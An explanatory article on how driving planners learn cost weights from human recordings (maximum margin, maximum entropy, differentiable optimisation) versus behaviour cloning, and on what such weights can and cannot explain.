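# Interpretability of learned cost functions and end-to-end imitation in autonomous driving

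## Two ways to learn driving from people

A self-driving car's planner is the software that decides where the car will go over the next few seconds. It outputs a trajectory, which is a path that specifies where the car will be at each moment. Many planners learn part of their job from recordings of human drivers, in one of two main ways. One kind of planner scores possible trajectories on a list of named faults, such as harsh braking or passing too close to somebody, and learns from human driving how heavily to count each fault. The other kind is a neural network that learns to output whatever a human driver did in the same situation. Researchers tend to call the first kind interpretable, meaning that a person can look inside it and see why the car did what it did, and the second a black box. If they are right, a regulator could read a car's priorities from a short list of numbers, and perhaps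 also the priorities of the drivers it learned from.

### From sensors to a trajectory

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes most robots as running a loop of seeing, thinking and acting. In a car, the loop starts with cameras and, in many vehicles, radar and lidar, which measures distance using reflected laser light. Perception software turns the raw signals into objects with positions and speeds, such as a cyclist fifteen metres ahead travelling at about 15 km/h. Prediction software estimates where each object will go next, often as several possible futures with a probability for each. The planner combines these predictions with the map and route to produce a trajectory, and a controller operates the steering, motor and brakes to follow it. As the car moves, the sensors take new readings and the loop repeats.

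*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into choosing the roads, choosing the manoeuvre (follow, change lane, yield) and calculating the exact trajectory. It treats the trajectory calculation as an optimisation problem, in which the planner finds the lowest-cost motion that the car can physically perform without hitting anything. The resulting trajectory therefore depends heavily on what the cost includes and who decided that.

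One street scene can illustrate both kinds of planner. A car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with a painted centre line. The driver hangs back for a couple of seconds, sees that nothing is coming, moves out over the line, passes with a good gap and pulls back in. The car's sensors and computers record all of it.

### Adding up named costs

A sub-cost is a number that measures one named undesirable aspect of a trajectory, for instance how far the car strays over the centre line. A weight is the factor by which the planner multiplies that number before adding it to the others. With sub-costs c₁ to cₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the total cost of a trajectory τ is

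f(τ) = w · c(τ) = w₁c₁(τ) + w₂c₂(τ) + … + wₙcₙ(τ)

A weighted-sum planner computes f for many candidate trajectories and picks the one where f is lowest.

The planner in *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Sadat, Ren and colleagues, 2019), built at Uber's self-driving division, is a clear example. It plans ten seconds ahead. It lists the manoeuvres that the traffic rules allow at that location and generates a set of trajectories for each by combining speed profiles with sideways movements. It then computes 30 sub-costs for every trajectory and selects the one with the lowest overall cost. A numerical optimiser refines that trajectory using the same cost function.

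One sub-cost penalises the car for coming within a safety distance of an obstacle. The planner squares the amount of intrusion and scales the result by the car's speed, so the same gap is penalised more heavily when the car is going faster. Another sub-cost covers jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, which passengers feel as jolting. Distance travelled along the route counts as a reward. The engineers also made what is in a sense a moral choice before any learning began. For pedestrians, they placed a stopping point on the car's path and penalised any trajectory that runs past it, so that swerving round a person to get ahead brings no benefit.

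For the cyclist, three sub-costs are enough to show the mechanism. The numbers here are invented.

| Candidate trajectory | Too close (weight 5) | Over the line (weight 2) | Delay (weight 1.5) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Move out and pass | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7.5 |

The planner moves out and passes, as the human driver did. It would have stayed behind if the weight on crossing the line had been above 2.5 and everything else had been the same. Learning from the recording means looking for weights that give the driver's own trajectory the lowest cost, or close to it. The data do not determine what counts as "too close" or whether the cost function includes delay.

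### Copying the driver

Behaviour cloning does not use the list, so nobody has to define closeness. It trains a network by supervised learning, which means learning from examples with the right answer attached, to output what a human driver did in the same situation. The recordings supply pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ) of a situation and the driver's action in it. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the average gap between its output for sᵢ and the recorded aᵢ. In the cyclist scene, the input might be the camera images from the approach, and the answer the path that the driver then took. If the network outputs a path closer to the kerb than the driver's, training shifts every parameter a little in the direction that would have brought the output nearer to the driver's path.

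An end-to-end model is one network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor data into a trajectory or control commands. The term often appears alongside behaviour cloning, but it describes how much of the car's software the network covers, whereas behaviour cloning is a way of training. A planner trained by behaviour cloning can take its input from a separate perception module, and an end-to-end model can learn partly by trial and error. In the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), put thirty seconds of sensor input at around two billion tokens (the small units into which a network's input is cut), from which the network must produce roughly two, for the next steering and the next acceleration. With that much input, a network can easily learn to rely on something that merely accompanied the driver's action, and Elluswamy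 named such spurious correlations as a central difficulty.

Planners can learn very different amounts from the same few seconds behind the cyclist. In the simplest planner of Sadat and colleagues, those seconds can adjust only 30 weights. The team also tried 90 weights, with separate sets for keeping lane, changing left and changing right, and 1,890 weights, with a further set for each of 21 time steps. All three versions learned from 12,000 recorded scenarios. The largest stayed closest to the human drivers, with an average error of about 1.5 metres within three seconds, against 2.0 metres for the version with 30 weights. It is also harder to interpret, since few people will read 1,890 numbers. But an imitating network has at least millions of parameters, none of them named. Tesla's grew from about one billion to about ten billion with the version released in November 2026, according to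 a Chinese motoring columnist, 车界通识 (2026), in *FSD v15和Robotaxi是同款系统，无人出租要普及了吗？*. The comparison makes the weighted sum look somewhat easier to interpret than it is, because its 30 weights depend on perception and prediction software whose workings they do not describe.

### The claim, and two readings of a weight

The table shows why people call a weighted sum interpretable. The car moved out because waiting cost 9 and passing cost 7.5, and anybody can check the arithmetic. In their abstract, Sadat and colleagues contrast their "interpretable cost function" with planners that use "an uninterpretable neural network". They also cite a related paper, *End-to-end interpretable neural motion planner*, by Wenyuan Zeng and a team that shares some members with theirs. Hu and colleagues likewise describe traditional rule-based pipelines as interpretable and treat opacity as a persistent weakness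 of learned planners.

These papers mostly assert that their designs are interpretable. The experiments of Sadat and colleagues measure how close the planned trajectories are to human ones, how comfortable they are and how often they overlap with obstacles. None of the experiments has a person explain or predict a decision from the weights, and the paper does not report the learned weights. The claim may still be true, but the experiments did not test it.

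It is also unclear what a weight is supposed to reveal. Sadat and colleagues write that the weight vector "captures the importance of each sub-cost", which leaves open to whom each sub-cost is important.

On the machine reading, a weight describes what the planner optimises. A weight of 2 on crossing the line means that the program multiplies that sub-cost by 2 before adding it to the other sub-costs. Anyone with access to the code can confirm this. It is true by construction, so it would hold even if the weights had been chosen at random.

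On the human reading, the same weight of 2 means that the drivers in the recordings cared that much about the line, relative to closeness and delay. Inspecting the code cannot settle whether this is true. It is true only if the drivers chose, at least roughly, as if they were minimising that sum, and if the recordings show how they normally like to drive. Neither condition is obvious. The drivers who supplied the training data for Sadat and colleagues were told to drive smoothly and carefully and to respect all traffic rules, so a large weight on the speed limit might reflect those instructions rather than the drivers' own preferences. The fitted planner also drove more smoothly than the human drivers, with an average jerk of about 0.14 against their 0.24. Noise in the recordings could explain some of that difference, but it is still a reason to be cautious about treating the weights as a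 description of the drivers.

Reading a learned cost function as an account of human motives still has support in the literature. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes learning how an expert acts from asking why. It assigns the "why" to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost or reward function from behaviour, and describes the aim of that method as understanding the expert's motivations.

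Tesla makes a similar claim for networks that have no weights of this kind. Elluswamy explained the company's move away from separate, hand-designed modules by saying that "codifying human values is really difficult", and gave the example of a puddle that a car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. Elluswamy argued that a human who sees the empty road finds the answer obvious, but an engineer finds it very hard to write the trade-off between discomfort and risk as an explicit cost. Elluswamy went further in a post quoted by the Tesla news site Teslarati, writing that robots which learn from recordings of people pick up "values that are aligned with what humans value". The training supports a weaker claim, that the network will tend to act as the recorded drivers did when the situation resembles the recorded ones.

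### Testing against a recording and testing at the wheel

"Acts as the drivers did" can mean two things, depending on the test. In open-loop testing, engineers feed the planner a recorded scene, compare its plan with what the human driver did, and let the recording run on unchanged. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. In closed-loop testing, the planner drives, in a simulator or on a road, and its actions change what it encounters next.

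Suppose a cloned network plans to pass the cyclist 20 centimetres closer than the driver did. In an open-loop test, that is an error of 20 centimetres, and the next moment of the recording puts the car back where the human had it. In a closed loop, the car moves 20 centimetres closer, into a position that few of the recorded drivers reached. The network has less training data for that position, so its next output may be worse. Errors can build up in this way until the car is somewhere no competent driver would be.

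Sadat and colleagues cite such compounding errors as a weakness of imitation learning, but they tested their own planner only in open loop. Its plans overlapped with an obstacle within three seconds in 0.8% of 5,500 difficult scenarios, compared with 3.2% for a simpler planner. In a second count they excluded, among other things, vehicles more than 25 metres behind the car, on the ground that real drivers there would react, which recorded ones cannot do. The figures are good evidence that the planner proposes sensible trajectories from where a human driver has put the car, but much weaker evidence of how it would drive for ten minutes. Practitioners on both sides of the argument about architecture recognise this limit. Elluswamy warned that open-loop performance can look excellent without carrying over to the road, and Waymo calls replay alone insufficient.

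### What cars on the road use

As of late 2026, the best-known deployed systems run on large learned networks, and neither Tesla nor Waymo describes a planner that chooses by a weighted sum of named sub-costs. Tesla comes closest to the pure end-to-end design. Elluswamy describes a single network that takes in video and outputs control actions, and Tesla's release notes for the November 2026 version of its Full Self-Driving software, as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, announce upgrades to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million active subscriptions to that software, which requires a supervising driver, and a Robotaxi service in seven metropolitan areas. Waymo mixes the approaches. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its system end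 to end but has it produce explicit objects and road elements as intermediate outputs, adds reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) in simulation, and runs a separate layer that checks each trajectory against physics-based constraints and traffic laws. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that the labels exaggerate the difference between the companies, because "end-to-end" describes a way of training and not an architecture. It adds that even the British company Wayve, which markets itself on a single model, shows a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram. In what Waymo has published, named quantities appear mainly as intermediate outputs and in checks on what a network has already proposed.

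## How weights are learned from human driving

The weights of 5, 2 and 1.5 in the cyclist example are invented. Engineers used to set real weights by guessing a value, watching the car and guessing again. Sadat and colleagues complain that planning engineers spend much of their time on this tuning and have to redo it when other parts of the software change. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) had described the same problem with outdoor robots. The designer usually knows which path the robot should take, but finds it much harder to specify costs that would make it take that path. Ratliff and colleagues recorded the path and had a program search for the costs.

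Planners mostly learn weights from human driving in one of three ways. All three produce a list of weights, and as a description of the planner, a weight of 2 means much the same whichever method produced it. But the methods differ in their training objective, the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes, and this affects what we can infer about the drivers from that weight.

### Maximum margin

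Ratliff and colleagues require the human's trajectory to be cheaper than every alternative, and much cheaper than the very different ones. Write τ_h for the human trajectory and Δ(τ_h, τ) for a measure of how much an alternative τ differs from it. The weights should then satisfy

f(τ) ≥ f(τ_h) + Δ(τ_h, τ) for every alternative τ

Without the margin Δ, setting every weight to zero would satisfy the constraints, since all trajectories would have the same cost. The margin requires the human's path to have a lower cost than each alternative, by an amount that grows with how much the alternative differs from it. Real drivers are too inconsistent for any weights to meet all these constraints, so the method allows violations but penalizes them. It also penalizes large weights to keep them from growing unnecessarily. In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues trained the method on two different example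 paths over the same terrain, one that kept to the road and one that suggested a wish to stay hidden. The resulting cost functions led the robot along very different routes in a part of the map not used in training.

Sadat and colleagues applied the idea to cars. Planning software usually has a behaviour planner, which picks the manoeuvre, and a trajectory planner, which works out the precise motion. If each has its own costs, the second can spoil what the first has chosen. Sadat and colleagues give both the same cost function and the same weights. Besides the sub-costs for closeness, jerk and progress, their list includes:

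- overlap with the predicted position of another road user, averaged over the possible futures according to their probability
- distance from the lane centre, and straying too near the lane boundary
- headway, which measures whether the car could still brake comfortably if the vehicle in front braked hard
- failure to stop for crossing vehicles and traffic signals
- the number of lane changes still needed to get back to the route
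- speed above the limit
- a "cost-to-go", which penalises ending the ten-second plan too fast for what comes next, such as a sharp turn

The program then minimises the average violation over N recordings:

L_M(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ f(τ_h,i) + max over τ of { Δ(τ_h,i, τ) − f(τ) } ]

The cyclist table can show one update. Suppose that Δ is 3 for staying behind and 6 for squeezing past (these numbers are invented too). The human's choice, moving out, costs 7.5, so staying behind should cost at least 10.5 and squeezing past at least 13.5. Squeezing past costs 20, which is more than enough. Staying behind costs only 9, so it is the violator. The program subtracts the violator's sub-costs from the human's:

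g = (0, 3, 1) − (0, 0, 6) = (0, 3, −5)

The program then multiplies each weight by exp(−αg), where α is a small step size. With α = 0.03, the weight on crossing the line falls from 2 to 1.83 and the weight on delay rises from 1.5 to 1.74. Staying behind now has a cost of 10.5 and moving out has a cost of 7.2, so the difference satisfies the margin of 3. In practice, the program averages over the several trajectories that violate the margin most in each scene.

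The weight on closeness stayed at 5 because neither the human's trajectory nor the violator came too close to anyone. On this recording, any closeness weight above about 3.3 would give the human's trajectory the required margin, and the penalty on large weights would slowly reduce the weight from 5 towards that value. A maximum-margin weight is therefore roughly the smallest one that makes the human's trajectory beat the alternatives by the required margin, and it does not measure how much the driver minds being close to a cyclist.

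Engineers also influence the required cost margin between the human trajectory and an alternative. In the planner of Sadat and colleagues, this margin, Δ, is the distance between the two trajectories plus fixed additions for choosing a different manoeuvre and for undesirable outcomes. A large safety weight may therefore partly reflect those additions rather than the drivers' behaviour. The update also multiplies each weight by an exponential, which keeps positive weights positive, so the learned weights could not show a preference for jerk even if drivers had one.

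Engineers still use margins of this kind. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) train a network to assign costs to trajectories. They require a much larger margin for any trajectory that collides or leaves the road, even if it is close to the human's. This is sensible, since a small deviation from a good path can still cause a collision. The cost function's information about danger therefore comes partly from a rule and only partly from demonstrations.

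Sadat and colleagues added a second term to the objective, the squared distance between the human's trajectory and the planner's final output. In their experiments, most of the improvement came from a better search for the lowest-cost trajectory rather than from learning with this term. With 30 weights, the behaviour planner alone was on average 0.24 metres from the human within one second. Refining its choice to find a lower-cost trajectory, with the same weights, reduced this to 0.10 metres, and learning with the second term left it there. Within three seconds, the three figures were 2.10, 2.03 and 1.99 metres.

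The resulting planner also exceeded the speed limit by 0.39 km/h on average, against 0.14 for the human drivers, and got further along the route. Neither part of the objective directly compares average speeding or average progress. Sadat and colleagues consider these measures less indicative of quality than distance to the human path, which is fair for an engineering paper. But someone who read the weights as the drivers' priorities would think these drivers were in slightly more of a hurry than they were.

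### Maximum entropy

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does compare such averages. Ambiguity had been a problem for IRL from the start. Hu and colleagues name it as the main issue with Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method, which learned several driving styles in a highway simulation. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) also criticised the use of margins, which work badly when no single set of weights makes the recorded behaviour clearly better than every alternative. They point out that this happens often, because people behave imperfectly and the model leaves out things they respond to.

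So they stopped requiring the human to win. In their model the driver chooses partly at random, but cheap trajectories are more likely:

P(τ) = exp(−w · c(τ)) / Σ exp(−w · c(τ′)), summed over all candidates τ′

In the maximum entropy model, each extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely, and trajectories with equal cost are equally likely. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Many distributions would reproduce the drivers' average amount of braking, lost time and so on. The model uses the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preference that those averages do not require.

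Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose a car can approach the cyclist in three ways, each scored on two sub-costs, harsh braking and lost time. Both weights start at 1, and the human chose the second way.

| Candidate | Harsh braking | Lost time | Probability before | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going, then brake hard | 2 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
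| Slow down early (human's choice) | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Crawl all the way | 0 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The total costs are 2, 2 and 3. The program computes exp(−cost) for each, which gives 0.135, 0.135 and 0.050, and divides by their sum to get the probabilities in the fourth column. Next, it works out what the model would do on average. The model would incur 0.422 × 2 + 0.422 × 1 = 1.27 units of harsh braking and 0.422 × 1 + 0.155 × 3 = 0.89 units of lost time. The human incurred one unit of each. The gradient of the log-likelihood, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is the difference between the two:

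(1.27, 0.89) − (1, 1) ≈ (+0.27, −0.11)

The model brakes harder and loses less time than the human did, so the weight on braking has to rise and the weight on lost time has to fall. With a step size of 1, they become 1.27 and 0.89 respectively, and the probability of the human's choice rises from 0.42 to 0.44.

The updates stop when the model's averages over the whole data set equal the drivers' averages, apart from a small difference caused by any penalty on large weights. The maximum-entropy weight on braking is therefore the value at which a driver who chose at random according to the model would brake as much, on average, as the recorded drivers did.

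The overall size of the weights also affects the probability the model assigns to the human's choice. Weights of 1.5 and 1 give that choice a probability of 0.45, while weights of 15 and 10, which keep the same exchange rate between braking and time, give it 0.99. If this recording were the only training data, training would increase the weights without limit. In real data, drivers contradict each other and themselves, which stops the growth. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, say that larger weights describe a more deterministic driver. A weight can therefore be large because drivers care about the feature it applies to or because they choose consistently.

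Ziebart and colleagues take a guarantee about matching averages from Abbeel and Ng. If the drivers' real cost function is a weighted sum of the same sub-costs, a model that matches their average sub-costs also matches their average total cost, whatever the real weights are. This helps anyone who wants a car that drives like the people in the recordings, but it is less helpful to a person reading the learned weights, because the guarantee holds whether or not those weights are the real ones.

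Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of routes that 25 taxi drivers took around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks. It modeled the drivers' choice of roads rather than trajectories, using 22 features such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On trips kept out of training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gain over maximum margin is real but not large, and most of a taxi driver's route was predictable without learning any preferences.

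### Maximum entropy in a working planner

A trajectory planner cannot sum exponentials over every motion a car could make, so it sums them over the candidates it has generated, and the learned weights depend on which candidates those are. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) used a Volkswagen planner that generates about 4,000 candidates in each planning cycle and scores them on 12 features. The human's exact motion is not among them, so the program treats the nearest candidate as the human's choice.

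The initial weights influence what counts as human behaviour, because the planner uses its current weights to discard poor candidates as it goes. When Rosbach and colleagues started from an expert's weights, the stand-ins for the human were on average 7% closer to the real drive than when they started from random weights.

On test stretches, the learned weights brought the chosen trajectory 73% closer to the human's on straight roads and 43% closer on winding ones, compared with the random starting weights. Compared with the expert's weights, the gains were 22% and 4%. Training and testing both excluded traffic because the team had switched off object recognition. The team also trained separate weights for straight and winding roads. A driver with one fixed set of priorities should not need two sets of weights, so any difference between them probably reflects what the 12 features leave out.

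Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) directly compared maximum margin and maximum entropy on city driving in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*. They generated 10 to 30 candidates per scene, predicted how other road users would respond to each, and weighted features such as acceleration, headway and predicted collisions. Keeping everything else the same, they fitted the weights by maximum entropy and by maximum margin, and had an expert set them by hand. Both learned versions were clearly closer to the recorded driving than the hand-set one, and maximum entropy was only marginally closer than maximum margin. On this evidence, the choice between the two learning methods matters little for how the car drives, although it changes what a weight means.

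Huang and colleagues also replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that scored the same candidates. The weighted sum ranked the recorded behaviour among its top three in 69.9% of the 2,246 test scenes, and the network did so in 68.6%, so keeping the cost function readable did not reduce accuracy here. Some errors remained even when the planner received the true future movements of all other road users, and they attributed these partly to a linear cost function being too simple to capture what drivers do.

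Huang and colleagues learned the weights from recordings in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. As the "expert" in each scene, they used the vehicle that the dataset labels as the self-driving car, because its tracks contain no aggressive or unsafe behaviour. This choice matters to anyone who wants to read the weights as human priorities, because the weights describe how Waymo's own vehicles moved in those scenes, whether a person or software was driving. The weights were not fitted to the behaviour of the ordinary drivers around them.

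Even carefully fitted weights may need changes before a vehicle can use them. Morales and Ferreri recorded ten pairs of people driving single-seat mobility vehicles side by side along office corridors, and fitted weights by maximum entropy. Under the fitted model, the candidate closest to the driver's actual motion had a typical probability of about 3.5%, compared with 2.3% with equal weights and 0.8% by chance. The model did about as well on pairs left out of the fit. But each training example was a single instant, so the fit could not account for problems that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or one spinning in place. Several weights in the final planner therefore differ from the fitted ones. The recorded speeds also had a sharp peak at 1.24 metres per second, which reflected the vehicles' speed limiter, not the drivers' preferences.

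### Differentiating through the optimiser

A third approach treats the planner as one long calculation and works out how its output would change if a weight changed slightly. Neural networks learn the same way, and Sadat and colleagues used this method for the second term in their objective.

A case with one number shows how it works. Suppose that the car has to pick a speed u for passing the cyclist. The road allows 14 metres per second, and 8 would be the most comfortable. The planner minimises

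w₁(u − 14)² + w₂(u − 8)²

and the lowest point is at u = (14w₁ + 8w₂) / (w₁ + w₂). With both weights at 1, the planner picks 11. The driver passed at 12. From the formula, raising w₁ by a small amount raises the planned speed by 1.5 times that amount, and raising w₂ lowers it by as much. The program therefore raises w₁ a little and lowers w₂. At 1.15 and 0.85 the planned speed is 11.45, and further steps take it to 12.

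The team behind the comparison on city driving built a whole system around this, which they call DIPP: Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function*. A neural network takes in the last two seconds of traffic, predicts what the ten nearest road users will do over the next five, and proposes a starting plan for the car. An optimiser then improves the plan step by step. It searches for the sequence of accelerations and steering angles u that minimises

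½ Σᵢ ‖ωᵢ cᵢ(u)‖²

where the sub-costs cᵢ cover speed, comfort, lane position, red lights and distance to others. The weights ωᵢ sit inside the square, so doubling one quadruples its term. Training compares the finished plan with the recorded one and passes the error back through the optimiser's steps, which adjusts the weights, the starting plan and the predictions all at once.

This method learns whichever weights help bring the finished plan close to the recorded path, given the rest of the system. In a comment on their table of learned weights, Huang and colleagues warn that these may not reflect the weights in human driving. The design supports their warning, partly because training does not change the weights on safety and red lights. Huang and colleagues fixed these by hand at a large value, so the recordings could not change how heavily DIPP penalizes a near miss.

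The optimiser also stops early during training to save time. It takes only two steps, each covering 0.4 of the calculated correction. If the costs were simple squares, as in the passing-speed example, the plan would still be 36% (0.6 × 0.6) of its original distance from the minimum after those steps. The weights are therefore learned from plans that are only partly optimised. In testing, the planner uses the same weights, but the optimiser takes up to 50 steps and gets very close to the minimum.

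DIPP's predictions can also make it cautious. In one scene, it predicted that a cyclist might move in front of the car and planned to slow down, as the human driver had done. The cyclist never moved over. Huang and colleagues see this as an advantage and compare the prediction to a driver's belief, and they may be right that it makes for better plans. But training can either raise the cost of closeness or make the network predict more swerving cyclists. The resulting trajectory may be the same, but only the first change would be visible in the cost weights.

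### How well DIPP drives

Huang and colleagues compared DIPP with behaviour cloning on the Waymo data. One cloned network produced only the car's trajectory. Another, which also predicted the surrounding traffic, was essentially DIPP without the optimiser. They first tested both in open loop, then let them drive 100 recorded 15-second scenes.

| Planner | Open-loop error at 3 s | Collided | Left the route | Average progress |
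|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned network | 1.42 m | 40% | 60% | 8 m |
| Cloned network that also predicts traffic | 0.89 m | 42% | 58% | 11 m |
| Car-following formula, no learning | no figure | 28% | 0% | 49 m |
| Optimiser with separately trained predictions | 1.25 m | 7% | 0% | 76 m |
| DIPP | 1.19 m | 5% | 0% | 78 m |

Neither cloned network finished a single scene. The one with traffic prediction had the smallest open-loop error, at 0.89 metres after three seconds. In closed loop, where its errors carried forward, it was 11 metres from the human's position after the same time. A good open-loop result is therefore weak evidence of how well a network drives. The collision figures are rough because the other vehicles replay their recordings and do not react, so a vehicle that would have braked in real life can run into the back of a car that is slower than the original driver.

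The learned weights explain only a little of DIPP's lead over the cloned networks. A car-following formula with no learning never left the route, because it steers along a given path. The same optimiser with separately trained predictions and a cost function fixed in advance collided in 7 of 100 scenes, compared with 5 for DIPP, and that difference could easily be chance. The cloned networks mainly lacked an explicit route and something to pull them back to it.

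These results also concern driving quality rather than interpretability, since Huang and colleagues did not test whether anyone could predict or explain DIPP's decisions from its weights. The results don't show that networks in general drive badly either, because the cloned networks were small research baselines from 2022. Abouelazm and colleagues report that end-to-end models have since grown into systems such as UniAD and SparseDrive, which learn perception, prediction and planning together. They also report that planners with learned cost maps have often been less accurate in open loop than direct imitation. The large networks that Tesla and Waymo had on public roads by late 2026 are much more capable than a network that cannot finish fifteen seconds of driving.

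Huang and colleagues also replaced DIPP's learned components, one at a time, with something simpler. They counted a collision or leaving the route as a failure.

| Version of DIPP | Average open-loop error | Failed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.58 m | 5% |
| Weights set by hand | 1.83 m | 13% |
| Starting plan fixed at no braking and no steering | 2.67 m | 17% |
| Predictions from simple physics | 1.81 m | 19% |

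Learning the weights helped, but in closed loop it helped less than either of the other two components. In open loop, the starting plan mattered by far the most, because the optimiser improves a plan in small steps and can get stuck. For example, waiting behind a cyclist and passing with a good gap may both have a low cost, while a near miss in between has a high cost, so an optimiser that starts on one side of the near miss will tend to stay there. The starting plan comes from a network with unnamed parameters, built and trained much like the cloned network that failed every scene. The reason DIPP passed the cyclist instead of waiting may therefore lie in that network, and the weights may explain only how it passed.

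## What a sum of named costs explains

Once training has fixed the weights, researchers tend to call the resulting planner interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that people use this word as if everyone agreed on its meaning, when it covers several different properties. Lipton asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which property they mean. Four of them matter for a planner:

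- A person can follow the whole computation. Lipton's term is simulatability: someone with the inputs and the weights could work through every step in a reasonable time.
- Each part has a meaning. In Lipton's terms the model is decomposable, so that every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive description.
- The explanation is faithful, which means that it names what actually produced the decision and doesn't merely sound plausible.
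- A person can use the explanation to predict what the car will do, and to correct it.

A planner can have some of these properties without the others. Each of 1,890 weights may have a clear meaning even though nobody can follow the whole sum. A passenger who believes that "the car is nervous around bikes" may predict its behaviour quite well, although the planner doesn't compute nervousness. Lipton points out that people are not transparent in this way either. We explain our decisions after the fact, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

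### Splitting a decision into its parts

This example again has a car behind a cyclist, but with new invented numbers and only two candidates. The clearance sub-cost measures how far the gap to the cyclist falls short of a safe gap.

| Sub-cost | Weight | Waiting | Passing | Weight × (waiting − passing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Comfort | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Lost progress | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | +3.0 |
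| Total cost | | 3.4 | 2.8 | +0.6 |

The car passes, because 2.8 is less than 3.4. The last column shows why. For any two trajectories A and B,

f(A) − f(B) = Σ wᵢ (cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B))

so the difference in total cost splits into one contribution for each sub-cost. Lost progress favours passing by 3.0. Clearance and comfort favour waiting by 2.0 and 0.4, which leaves 0.6 in favour of passing. The split is exact, with nothing left over. It would be less clear-cut if the sub-costs interacted, for example if a small gap counted double during hard braking. Somebody would then have to decide how much of the extra cost to blame on the gap and how much on the braking, and there is more than one reasonable way to do that.

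The same numbers show how close the decision was. With everything else unchanged, the car would wait if the clearance weight exceeded 5.2, if the comfort weight exceeded 2.5, or if the weight on lost progress fell below 0.4.

With three terms, anyone can follow this explanation, and it is faithful because it is the calculation itself. But it explains why the car passed *instead of waiting*, and someone has to choose waiting as the alternative. A planner with 4,000 candidates, like the one Rosbach and colleagues used, will often have a runner-up almost identical to the winner, perhaps a few centimetres further left, and comparing those two doesn't explain anything a passenger wanted to know.

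*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) offers a good way to choose the comparison. Its planner guides an indoor robot by minimising a weighted sum of travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. For each of these measures, a program looks for a good alternative plan that would do noticeably better on it. The program then fills in a template to explain how much the robot would gain on that measure, how much it would lose on another, and that the gain isn't worth the loss. For instance, the robot might reject a route that is five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. In the cyclist example, the car could have kept a safe gap throughout by waiting, but would have lost six units of progress.

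Sukkerd and colleagues also noticed that a total such as "intrusiveness 7" means nothing to a listener, so their program instead reports how many places on the robot's route it would be somewhat or very intrusive in. A comfort sub-cost of 0.8 would be equally meaningless to a listener.

### Rudin's argument and two replies

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models, such as a sum of named costs, from the start instead of building a black box and explaining it afterwards. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin says it must be wrong somewhere, because if it imitated the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when.

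Even close agreement does not make an explanation faithful. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. Similarly, a driving network might slow down near schools because of the road markings, while an explanatory model that predicts its speed well attributes the slowing to the presence of children. On an unmarked road with many children, the explanatory model could then wrongly predict that the car will slow down.

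Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features. Huang and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since their neural network ranked the human's choice no better than their weighted sum did. But both models received a tidy description of the surrounding traffic, while a car has to start from raw images. Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better on raw images.

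*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies that science makes progress through simplifications. On this view, an approximate explanation can give people justified understanding if they are open about its limits and test it against evidence. I find this persuasive for the use Oh has in mind, where scientists learn about the world from a model, for example in biomedicine. An approximate explanation helps much less after a crash, when investigators need to know what that particular planner computed.

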